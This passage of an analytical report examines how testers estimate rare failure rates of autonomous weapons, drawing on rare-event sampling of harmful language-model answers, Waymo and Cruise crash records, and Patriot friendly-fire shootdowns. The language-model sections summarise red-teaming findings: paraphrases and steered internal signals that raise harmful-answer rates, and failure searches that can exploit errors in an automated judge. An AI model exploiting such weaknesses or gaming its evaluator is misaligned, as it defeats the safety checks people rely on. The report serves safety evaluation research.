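The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo, imitates a live test. The simulator draws engagements at random from the operational profile, and testers divide the number of failures by the number of runs to estimate the failure rate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that measuring an event with a probability of one in 100,000 takes about a million samples. That many samples would contain about ten events, giving a 95% margin of error of about 62% of the estimate. Reducing the margin to 20% takes almost 10 million samples.

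Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong object only in fog, and only in one of every 1,000 foggy engagements. If one engagement in 1,000 is foggy, the overall failure rate is one in a million, and plain Monte Carlo needs about 100 million runs to produce 100 failures. Testers can instead make half of the simulated engagements foggy, 500 times the true share, and count each failure as 1/500 of a failure. In 200,000 runs they see about 100 failures, which count as 0.2. Dividing 0.2 by 200,000 gives the same rate of one in a million, with 1/500 as many runs.

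In general, testers weight each run x by its probability in real use, p(x), divided by its probability in the altered simulator, q(x). With h(x) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimate from n runs is:

(1/n) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

The correction is accurate only if the frequencies used in it are accurate. If one engagement in 100 is really foggy, the weapon's failure rate is ten times the estimate. The method can also miss failures that the testers did not expect. Suppose the same weapon also fails once in a million engagements in clear weather, so that its true failure rate is about two in a million. There is a 90% chance that the 100,000 clear runs will contain no failure, and the testers will then report about one in a million with a misleadingly small margin of error.

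Language models are convenient for testing these methods because researchers can run the real program many times without simulating a world around it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most probable word at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

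To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made the models more willing to comply by changing their internal signals. They then weighted each answer by how probable it was in the unaltered model. This method matched plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also report much lower estimates, including one of five in a trillion, but their plain samples of 10,000 answers are far too small to check these.

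Rewording a request could greatly change the probability that a language model gave a harmful answer. Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for one paraphrase of it. If a weapon's vision system is similarly sensitive, even an exact failure rate for one simulated scene would be little help in predicting the failure rate for the same scene from a slightly different angle.

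### Searching for failures

Importance sampling works best when testers already know roughly where the failures are, while adaptive methods search for them. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the conditions the tested system faces, such as sensor noise and the movements of other aircraft. Its designers reward it for causing a failure and penalise it for using improbable events, so it learns to find relatively likely ways for the system to fail.

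Suppose such a search finds, after 200 runs, that a weapon attacks a bus half hidden by smoke. The failure rate isn't one in 200, because the program was steering the runs towards failure. To calculate the rate, testers need to know how often the weapon will meet buses half hidden by smoke. They also have to add the rates of all other failures, including those the search missed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that searches can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others by covering the wrong cases. In war, though, an enemy may be able to arrange an otherwise rare situation, so a list of possible failures may be more useful than an estimate of how often they would occur by chance.

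A search for failures can also produce a failure rate if testers keep track of how strongly they steered it. Parulekar and Liu (2026) use adaptive multilevel splitting to do this in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For a weapon, testers might start by simulating 1,000 random engagements and scoring each by how close it came to a wrongful attack. They keep the closest 10% and copy them until they have 1,000 again. They then change the copies slightly at random, rejecting any change that moves a copy further from failure than the 10% cut-off. They repeat this until the cut-off reaches failure, then multiply the fractions they kept. Six stages at 10% each give a probability of one in a million. In the ideal case, these 6,000 runs give an estimate as precise as about 18 million plain runs would, although changing the copies takes additional runs.

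Liu and colleagues use a related method, which copies promising half-finished answers and divides each answer's probability weight among its copies. They prove that the estimate is correct on average, however badly the program chooses which answers to copy. This does not ensure that any single estimate is close to the true probability. A method that returned zero in 99 of 100 runs and 100 times the true probability in the other would also be correct on average.

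Parulekar and Liu report that for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, importance sampling often returns an estimate of zero because it never finds an input that triggers the event. An assessor could mistake that zero for evidence of safety. Parulekar and Liu's method produces fewer zeros, but they tested it only on very small models and had to assume a distribution for the models' internal signals. A perfect guide for the search would have to give the probability that each unfinished run will end in the event. As *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes, at the start of a run this is the probability that the testers want to estimate.

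In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Feng and colleagues combined learning with reweighting. They trained simulated cars to behave dangerously around a driverless car at critical moments, then corrected for how unusual the manoeuvres were. This made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same gain applied to measuring fatality rates, Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles would shrink to between 88,000 and 8.8 million. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites this approach as evidence that learning methods can expose failures. But Feng and colleagues could base their correction on records of how people drive, and nobody has similar records of how an enemy will react to a weapon it has never faced.

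### Extrapolating from near misses

Testers can also learn from successes that were nearly failures. Jones and colleagues used them to forecast, from a much smaller test, how a language model would respond to many thousands of requests for dangerous information. They measured the probability of a harmful answer to each test request and extrapolated from the highest values.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in requests has halved the exponent. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a probability of 10⁻², or 1%, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a probability of 10⁻¹, or 10%. Jones and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to the ten riskiest requests in each test.

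Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Of the misuse forecasts that went from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The average error across the settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have been very far off. They never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and assumed that the test requests came from the same mix as those in use.

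The method did worse on requests from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to toxic prompts and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum show that such forecasts fail when a rare kind of input is missing from the test. In one experiment, 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Results on the ordinary prompts did not indicate how dangerous the attacks were. A weapon's developers could extrapolate from how close its network came to classifying buses as armoured vehicles, but their forecast would have the same problem if the enemy used a decoy that was missing from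 the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the model so that its risks follow the curve, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their main experiments. Without their main safeguards, this training also improved the forecasts, but partly by making the model more dangerous. Its highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

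### What the simulator leaves out

All these methods estimate how often a weapon fails in the simulator. That rate matches the failure rate in war only if the simulator includes the causes of failure. A simulator of the M85 based on Norway's tests might have treated trees as harmless, because the army had seen no submunitions caught in its spruces.

For a weapon that recognises targets, the simulator also has to reproduce glare, dirt on the lens and the sensor's own faults. A neural network can react to details that people do not notice, so an image that looks real to a person may still not be realistic enough to test the network. The simulated enemy also has to adapt, but it can only use tactics that the simulator allows.

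In a report for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list reasons to doubt trials of machine-learning components, including flawed test equipment, poor fidelity and missing edge cases. They suggest remedies such as using several simulations of different fidelity and inserting faults based on known incidents. These precautions are sensible, but inserting faults based on known incidents does little to protect against a failure nobody has seen.

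In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and whatever judges each result can be completely trusted.

Even a small doubt about the simulator can limit what simulated successes establish. Suppose a weapon succeeds in a million simulated engagements, but there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits its main failure. If that failure occurs in one of every 100 real engagements, the chance of failure in the next real engagement is at least 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. That is about 33 times the upper bound of three in a million that the simulated successes would otherwise establish at 95% confidence. Running a billion more simulated engagements would not help, because a simulator that omits the failure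 would keep producing successes however often the failure occurs in real engagements.

Real trials do help, because the omitted failure can occur in them. About 460 real trials without a failure would reduce its contribution to the risk from one in 10,000 to one in a million. A rarer omitted failure takes longer to find but also adds less risk, so about 3,700 failure-free trials are enough to reduce its contribution to one in a million, whatever its rate. At $4 million each, they would cost about $15 billion, compared with $12 trillion for 3 million real trials.

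Simulation could in principle replace most of the trials, but only if the testers can justify putting the chance of an omission at 1%. If the chance is 10%, they need about 40,000 real engagements. Estimating that chance raises the same difficulty as justifying a strong prior, because it requires a record of how often similar simulators have left out something important.

### Who judges three million engagements?

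A simulator records what each object is, so testers can easily tell whether a weapon attacked a bus or a tank, which they often can't do in war. But they can't determine from the record alone whether the commander intended the attack or whether the damage was excessive. Judging 3 million engagements at one minute each would take one person about 25 years of full-time work, so a program has to do most of it.

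A program that wrongly reported a failure in one of every 10,000 harmless engagements would produce about 300 false reports in 3 million runs, which people could review. Missed failures are more dangerous because nobody reviews the runs that the program has passed. Angell and colleagues, who used language models as judges, acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable system could behave harmfully undetected. Searching for failures can make the problem worse, because a search program rewarded for every reported failure may learn to exploit errors in the judge or the simulator.

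### Test ranges and the F-35 simulator

Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy pilot, argues in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) that testing AI weapons only in simulation may never reveal their hidden failures. Cummings notes that some of the most common types of driverless-car crash emerged only on public roads, and wants countries to invest in physical test ranges and share the results.

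That is better evidence for operational experience than for test ranges, because the companies discovered those crashes in ordinary traffic. Ranges are artificial too, and Norway's range trials missed most of the M85's problem. Still, a range has real sensors, weather and objects, so it can expose some errors that a simulator's designers did not think of.

A study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, found that physical testing may be impossible for some new technologies. The Pentagon will then have to rely more on models. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, who cite the study in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, consider simulation a supplement to realistic trials, not a substitute. They warn that even a slightly inaccurate model can give dangerously optimistic results.

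The Department of Defense decides whether to trust a model in three steps. Verification checks that the program matches its designers' specification. Validation checks how well the model represents the real world for its intended use, for example by comparing its results with flight tests. Accreditation is an official decision that the model is acceptable for a particular purpose.

Building a credible simulator can take a long time, as the F-35 fighter's Joint Simulation Environment shows. It simulates battles that would be too expensive or dangerous to stage on a range. According to Schmidt and colleagues, the programme underestimated the difficulty at first, abandoned its design and started again. The second attempt succeeded, and they call the result a "gold standard". But the simulator came into use only after the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft, so the problems found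 in operational testing were more expensive to fix.

Validation works much better for common failures than for rare ones. If a simulator omits a failure that occurs on one flight in 100, then 300 real flights have a 95% chance of revealing it. If the failure occurs on one flight in 100,000, the chance is 0.3%. Testers can raise these chances by staging the situations in which the simulator predicts trouble. If the aircraft behaves as predicted, that is good evidence that the simulator is accurate in those situations. Testers also need real trials chosen without using the simulator, to find failures it does not predict.

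## What did driverless cars reveal on the road that testing had not shown?

Driverless cars have the largest public record of any autonomous system. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its safety data. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) had put the total at just over 220 million. If the fleet kept adding about 50 million miles a quarter, it reached roughly 350 million by the start of December.

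That distance exposes faults that a test fleet would probably miss. A fault that appears once in 10 million miles had about a 12% chance of appearing in the 1.3 million miles that Google's test cars had driven by 2015. It should appear about 27 times in 271 million miles.

### Common crashes and serious injuries

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes. The ranges allow for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for errors in the human crash rate.

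| Crashes to June 2026 | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance can't explain the difference in injury crashes. The figure for serious injuries rests on only three crashes, but the gap is wide enough to rule out chance there too. If the cars were lucky, their true rate might have produced nearly nine such crashes on average. The estimated human rate would have to be more than six times too high for the cars to be no better than people.

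### Choosing the human rate

Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police records and traffic counts in the counties where its cars operate. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense parts of a city have more crashes. American police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to allow for them. It doesn't make this correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

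Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company records the miles and crashes of its own cars, so the fair comparison is with the per-vehicle rate.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these "yes" or "maybe" crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

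| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |

The two studies find almost exactly the same reduction, but their rates for both driverless cars and human drivers differ by a factor of about 2.5. This is partly because Teoh and colleagues left out Waymo's minor incidents, while Waymo raised the human rate to account for unreported crashes and busy districts. Comparing Waymo's higher rate for its own cars with the lower rate for human drivers gives the smallest reduction, 55%. The choice of human rate greatly affects how much safer the cars look, but they look safer than human drivers with either rate.

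One objection to both comparisons is that robotaxis often drive without passengers, and an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymos had been empty, and that crashes of empty cars caused fewer injuries. If those crashes had hurt people as often as crashes of occupied cars did, the number of crashes with an injury or an unknown outcome would rise from 21 to about 29, and the rate would still be about two-thirds below the human rate. Waymo points out that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

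Another objection is that the human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues think it is fair to compare the cars with the way people actually drive, but they deny that beating this average makes a fleet "safe". Swiss Re, an insurer, and Waymo compared Waymo's cars with a somewhat better group, people driving recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than this group.

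Cummings rejects the claim that the software drives better than people, because remote staff still help every company's cars. Waymo replies that its staff give the car information in unusual situations. This dispute doesn't affect the crash rate of the service as a whole, but it limits what that rate proves about the software alone. Similarly, if an operator can veto a drone's targets, the drone's failure rate in service is limited evidence about its software alone.

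### Deaths are still too rare

A zero-failure test needs 275 million miles without a death to show that driverless cars are no deadlier than American drivers in general. Waymo had driven almost that far by June 2026, but one of its cars had been in a fatal crash. According to the *waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour killed one person in San Francisco in January 2025 when it hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human rate also includes fatal crashes in which a car was hit while waiting at a light, so leaving this one out would bias the comparison.

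The human drivers that Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in a fatal crash once every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. They had three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal. A fleet as dangerous as the human drivers would have at most one fatal crash about 2% of the time, and at most three about 15% of the time. If all three crashes were fatal, Waymo's record is weak evidence that its cars are any safer.

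Six is probably too many to expect. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slow crashes kill fewer people. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

In the meantime, Waymo cites simulations in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced a human driver with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for crashes that people cause, but a set of human crashes is unlikely to include the kinds that only a machine would cause, and some of those happened once the cars were on the road.

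### Braking for things that aren't there

Cummings sorts the crashes that self-driving cars had in California in 2023 into four groups:

| Cause | Share of crashes | Anticipated, according to Cummings |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for an obstacle that probably did not exist | 50% | No |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | No |
| Missed detections | 10% | Yes |
| Planning errors | 7% | Yes |

In the largest group, the car brakes hard when nothing is in its way and the driver behind runs into it. Nobody is sure why this happens, though shadows and a low sun may contribute. The missed detections include poles, gates and flooded roads. The cars' laser range-finders can miss long, thin objects and can't measure the depth of water. Planning errors happen when a car detects its surroundings correctly but chooses a bad path, for example because it wrongly predicts how a cyclist will move.

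By this account, designers had anticipated the causes of only 17% of the crashes. That figure probably overstates their surprise, because Cummings also writes that researchers have long known that the sensors can detect obstacles that don't exist. Designers may have missed how often these false detections would cause a crash. A car that brakes for a shadow on an empty test track merely stops, and testers could easily record this as a nuisance, but in city traffic there is often another car close behind that could hit it.

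The percentages may also describe one company more than the industry. Cruise and Waymo had 54 driverless crashes in 2023 that Teoh and colleagues judged serious enough for a police report. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, had 38 of them. It stopped driverless operations that October.

Cummings finds it worrying that half of the crashes involved a car struck from behind, compared with only about 30% of human crashes. But a large share doesn't imply a high rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the types of crash that driverless cars and people have, explains that a type of crash becomes a smaller share of the total if its rate falls by more than the total does. By the same logic, a type whose rate falls by less becomes a larger share. Rear-end crashes account for about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected from human drivers, but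 Waymo had 88 of them when human drivers would have had 169. Their share rose because other types fell much further, such as injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which fell by 96%.

Unnecessary braking may still be reducing the cars' safety advantage over human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The 40% figure is based on only 13 crashes, and its margin of error includes no difference.

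Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. A driverless car can't prevent all of these crashes, but its designers have to predict how it will respond to other drivers' mistakes.

### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

The best-known failure of that kind happened in San Francisco in late 2023. A human-driven car hit a woman who was crossing the street at night and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, and she ended up underneath it, where it had no sensors that could detect her. It then moved to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She spent almost a year in hospital.

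Cummings reports that the car predicted a collision at least seven seconds before it hit the woman, yet it sped up and did not sound its horn. Its camera captured her just before its motion sensors registered the impact. A person would have used this information to work out where she was, but the car's software did not keep track of her once she was out of sight.

Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, and a car tested separately on braking and pulling over might have passed both tests. The harm came from a sequence that began with another driver's mistake. Large fleets drive so far that rare sequences recur. In a similar crash in Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

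Teoh and colleagues write that the Cruise crash and an earlier one in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to shut down both companies' programmes. Nobody outside Cruise could compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, because American rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate.

### School buses

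American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Designers certainly knew this simple rule, but a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus, which led the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation in October 2025. Waymo told the regulator that it had finished updating the software on all affected cars by 17 November, and it filed a recall in December.

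A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

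This shows that the fix did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have helped, because the fleet was growing. If the fix had halved the rate of incidents per mile and the cars then drove three times as far, 60% of the incidents would still have come after it. To judge how well the fix worked, the regulator would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it, and how many they passed illegally. The total number of incidents isn't public.

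To show with 95% confidence that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses, the company would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, or roughly one per car. A fleet of this size can easily reach that number, provided that the company recognises and records every encounter.

Waymo's December 2025 recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. Crash statistics don't include a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anything, however many miles they cover. They also rarely include cases of robotaxis delaying emergency vehicles, as *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* points out. In March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. A fleet can have an excellent crash rate and still break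 a safety rule repeatedly, and the crash rate won't show the violations until someone is hurt.

### Judging a fleet before and after it is in use

Waymo's mileage might seem to refute the RAND calculation, in which 100 test cars need 400 years to measure a fatality rate. The software researcher Derek Jones made a similar objection on a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025. He called the 400 years "just silly" and asked why RAND had assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, at 25 miles per hour, they would cover the same 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Jones also pointed to the large number of cars that Tesla sells, but he did not know how many miles they drive themselves.

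Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND was asking whether test driving could justify letting the cars operate on a large scale, which is a different problem from judging a fleet that has already done so. Strigini drew the same distinction in aviation. Regulators can look back and see that most types of large airliner have had few accidents, but when they certify a new type, they have to decide whether it will be equally safe or will be one of the rare types that kill many people before engineers correct the design.

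Jones is right about the arithmetic, but a regulator would have to allow the 100,000 cars onto the road before the evidence exists. The cars would drive about 625 million miles a year. If they were ten times as deadly as human drivers, about 11 people would die in the first two months, and the regulator would learn only from those deaths that the cars were dangerous.

Companies can reduce this risk by expanding in stages, as regulators could require for a new airliner. Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, so crashes would have revealed a much more dangerous car before the fleet became large. The software also changed over those years, so the early miles are weaker evidence about the current cars.

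Strigini also mentioned another RAND report, which recommends adopting driverless cars early because this would make the roads much safer sooner. Following that recommendation would mean accepting more risk for today's road users in return for a benefit to later ones. More mileage can't settle whether that exchange is fair, because that is an ethical question.

Even after cars are in use, evidence about the worst outcomes accumulates slowly. At 200 million miles a year, Waymo alone would need more than 40 years to cover RAND's 8.8 billion miles, though driving more miles each year would shorten this considerably.

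### How much of this applies to weapons

A weapon's developers could do the same, first using it in small numbers in an easy setting and then expanding. They should expect some known faults to matter more in use than in tests, as driverless cars' false detections did once other drivers were close behind.

Waymo's robotaxis drive more than half a million miles every day, mostly without incident, and each uneventful mile adds a little evidence about their safety. Few weapons are used that steadily. Even with this much driving, Waymo can't yet reliably compare its cars' death rate with that of human drivers.

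Driverless-car companies must also report even minor crashes to the American government. Teoh and colleagues and Cummings could not have done their analyses without that rule. Cummings notes that armed forces are unwilling to share information about such problems. The car companies are not very open with one another either. Cummings contrasts them with the airlines, which shared accident reports when they introduced more automation in the 1990s.

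Other road users also don't try to make the cars fail. A third of the crashes that Cummings studied came from actions that were merely unexpected. An enemy would search for such actions and repeat the ones that caused failures, so a weapon's past failure rate would be a poor guide to its failure rate in the next battle. Even without an enemy, Waymo's figures apply only to roads like the ones its cars have used, and its main cities get hardly any snow.

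Weapons also lack a well-measured human baseline. Even for driving, the baseline is uncertain. Teoh and colleagues had data on 222 billion miles and about 900,000 police-reported crashes, yet their estimate of the human injury rate differed from Waymo's estimate by a factor of 2.5.

The school-bus case suggests that an army would need to log the targets its weapons select, even when they don't fire, and have somebody review the log. If a weapon selects an ambulance and then loses sight of it before firing, there is no casualty or wreck to reveal the error. Without the log and the review, the army will count the mission as a success.

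## Why do surprises in complex systems undermine low estimates?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in less than two weeks, killing three airmen. Patriot is an air-defence system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its main job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, but a battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

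Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are much easier to mistake for one another. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, had advised against using the automatic mode against aircraft.

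### The Tornado

Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado returning from Iraq was descending towards an air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado fitted them.

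The battery then used identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded radio signal which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, and both airmen died instantly.

The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning, although ground crew had checked it before the flight. The battery could have tried a simpler IFF code, but it had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew knew little about other aircraft in the area. The procedures for returning aircraft did not take the Patriots' positions into account. Even so, the computer would probably have reclassified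 the Tornado if the battery's crew had waited for the aircraft's flight path to change.

### The F/A-18

After this accident, commanders put the launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready, which was supposed to give people time for a second look.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that Patriot radars operating close together could create such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, and the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and had forgotten or never knew that the batteries were in automatic mode.

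The interceptor's own seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18. UPI (2003) reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, had told family in his last email that avoiding Patriots was one of the main worries of flying over Iraq.

The standby order was a sensible precaution, but it dangerously changed the meaning of "ready." An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

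### Two in eleven, or two in millions?

Patriot also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, instead considered how many chances Patriot units had to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and there were about 60 Patriot fire units, each with its own radar. If every unit had seen every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million such chances.

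| Way of counting | Occasions | Rate of wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Per engagement | 11 | 18% |
| Per friendly flight | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Per possible observation | 2.46 million | 1 in 1.2 million |

The rate per engagement depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles instead of nine and Patriot had engaged them all, two wrongful engagements would have been 2% of the total, even though Patriot would have treated friendly aircraft no better. The rate per observation better measures how well the system distinguished friend from foe, but the number of observations is very uncertain. If each flight came within view of only five units on average, the rate would be about one in 100,000.

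With only two accidents, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% range is 2% to 52% per engagement, and one in 10 million to one in 340,000 per possible observation. Which accidents to count is also open to argument. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, including one in which a US F-16 destroyed a Patriot unit whose radar had locked on to it.

On the most favourable count, Patriot would have met a limit of one wrongful engagement per million observations. It still killed three airmen in a month because there were so many observations.

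Human pilots make such mistakes too, so the Patriot record doesn't show that automation is worse. Investigators suspect that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. In December an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 in the Middle East. Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, reported that the military blamed "incorrect targeting" but would not call it friendly fire. If armed forces label the same kind of accident differently, anyone calculating a rate from their records may miss some.

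### Which failures were new?

People had noticed most of Patriot's weaknesses before the war. The Defense Science Board wrote that the encrypted IFF system had performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but according to a later account that Ding cites, the Army did not correct the problem or cover it in training. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned about overreliance on the automatic mode. The Army admitted in a briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of aircraft.

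The ghost track was the main surprise, and Ding considers it relatively unpredictable. The fault occurs only with two radars, so a test with a single battery could not have revealed it. The standby procedure was also only days old.

Knowing each weakness was not enough to predict how often they would combine. Suppose engineers list 50 conditions that might contribute to an accident, such as a silent transponder or missing codes. These form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. Testing every set of five once would take about 2.1 million trials, and the engineers would still need to know how often each set occurs in war.

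### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw and operators can't follow. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that a failure spreads before anyone has time to understand it.

Ding explains that tight coupling and complexity place conflicting requirements on an organisation. Tight coupling requires central control, because a small mishap can quickly become a disaster, while complexity requires people on the spot who understand the system to make decisions. The battery crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide within a minute, without the wider information available at headquarters.

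Extra safeguards may not solve the problem, because each one adds new interactions, as the standby order did. But Perrow's theory does not provide a failure rate. An accident can be inevitable in the long run and still happen only once in a billion hours, which would satisfy the strictest threshold. The theory is a reason to distrust a low estimate calculated from the design alone, but it does not show how far off the estimate is.

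*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) applies the theory to autonomous weapons. Scharre assumes the weapon works well in most conditions and asks how much damage a failure could do before someone corrects it. If a faulty weapon attacks a wrong target every two minutes and its operators need 20 minutes to notice and stop it, a single fault causes about ten wrongful attacks. In the worst case, the weapon continues until it runs out of ammunition.

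### When every copy fails at once

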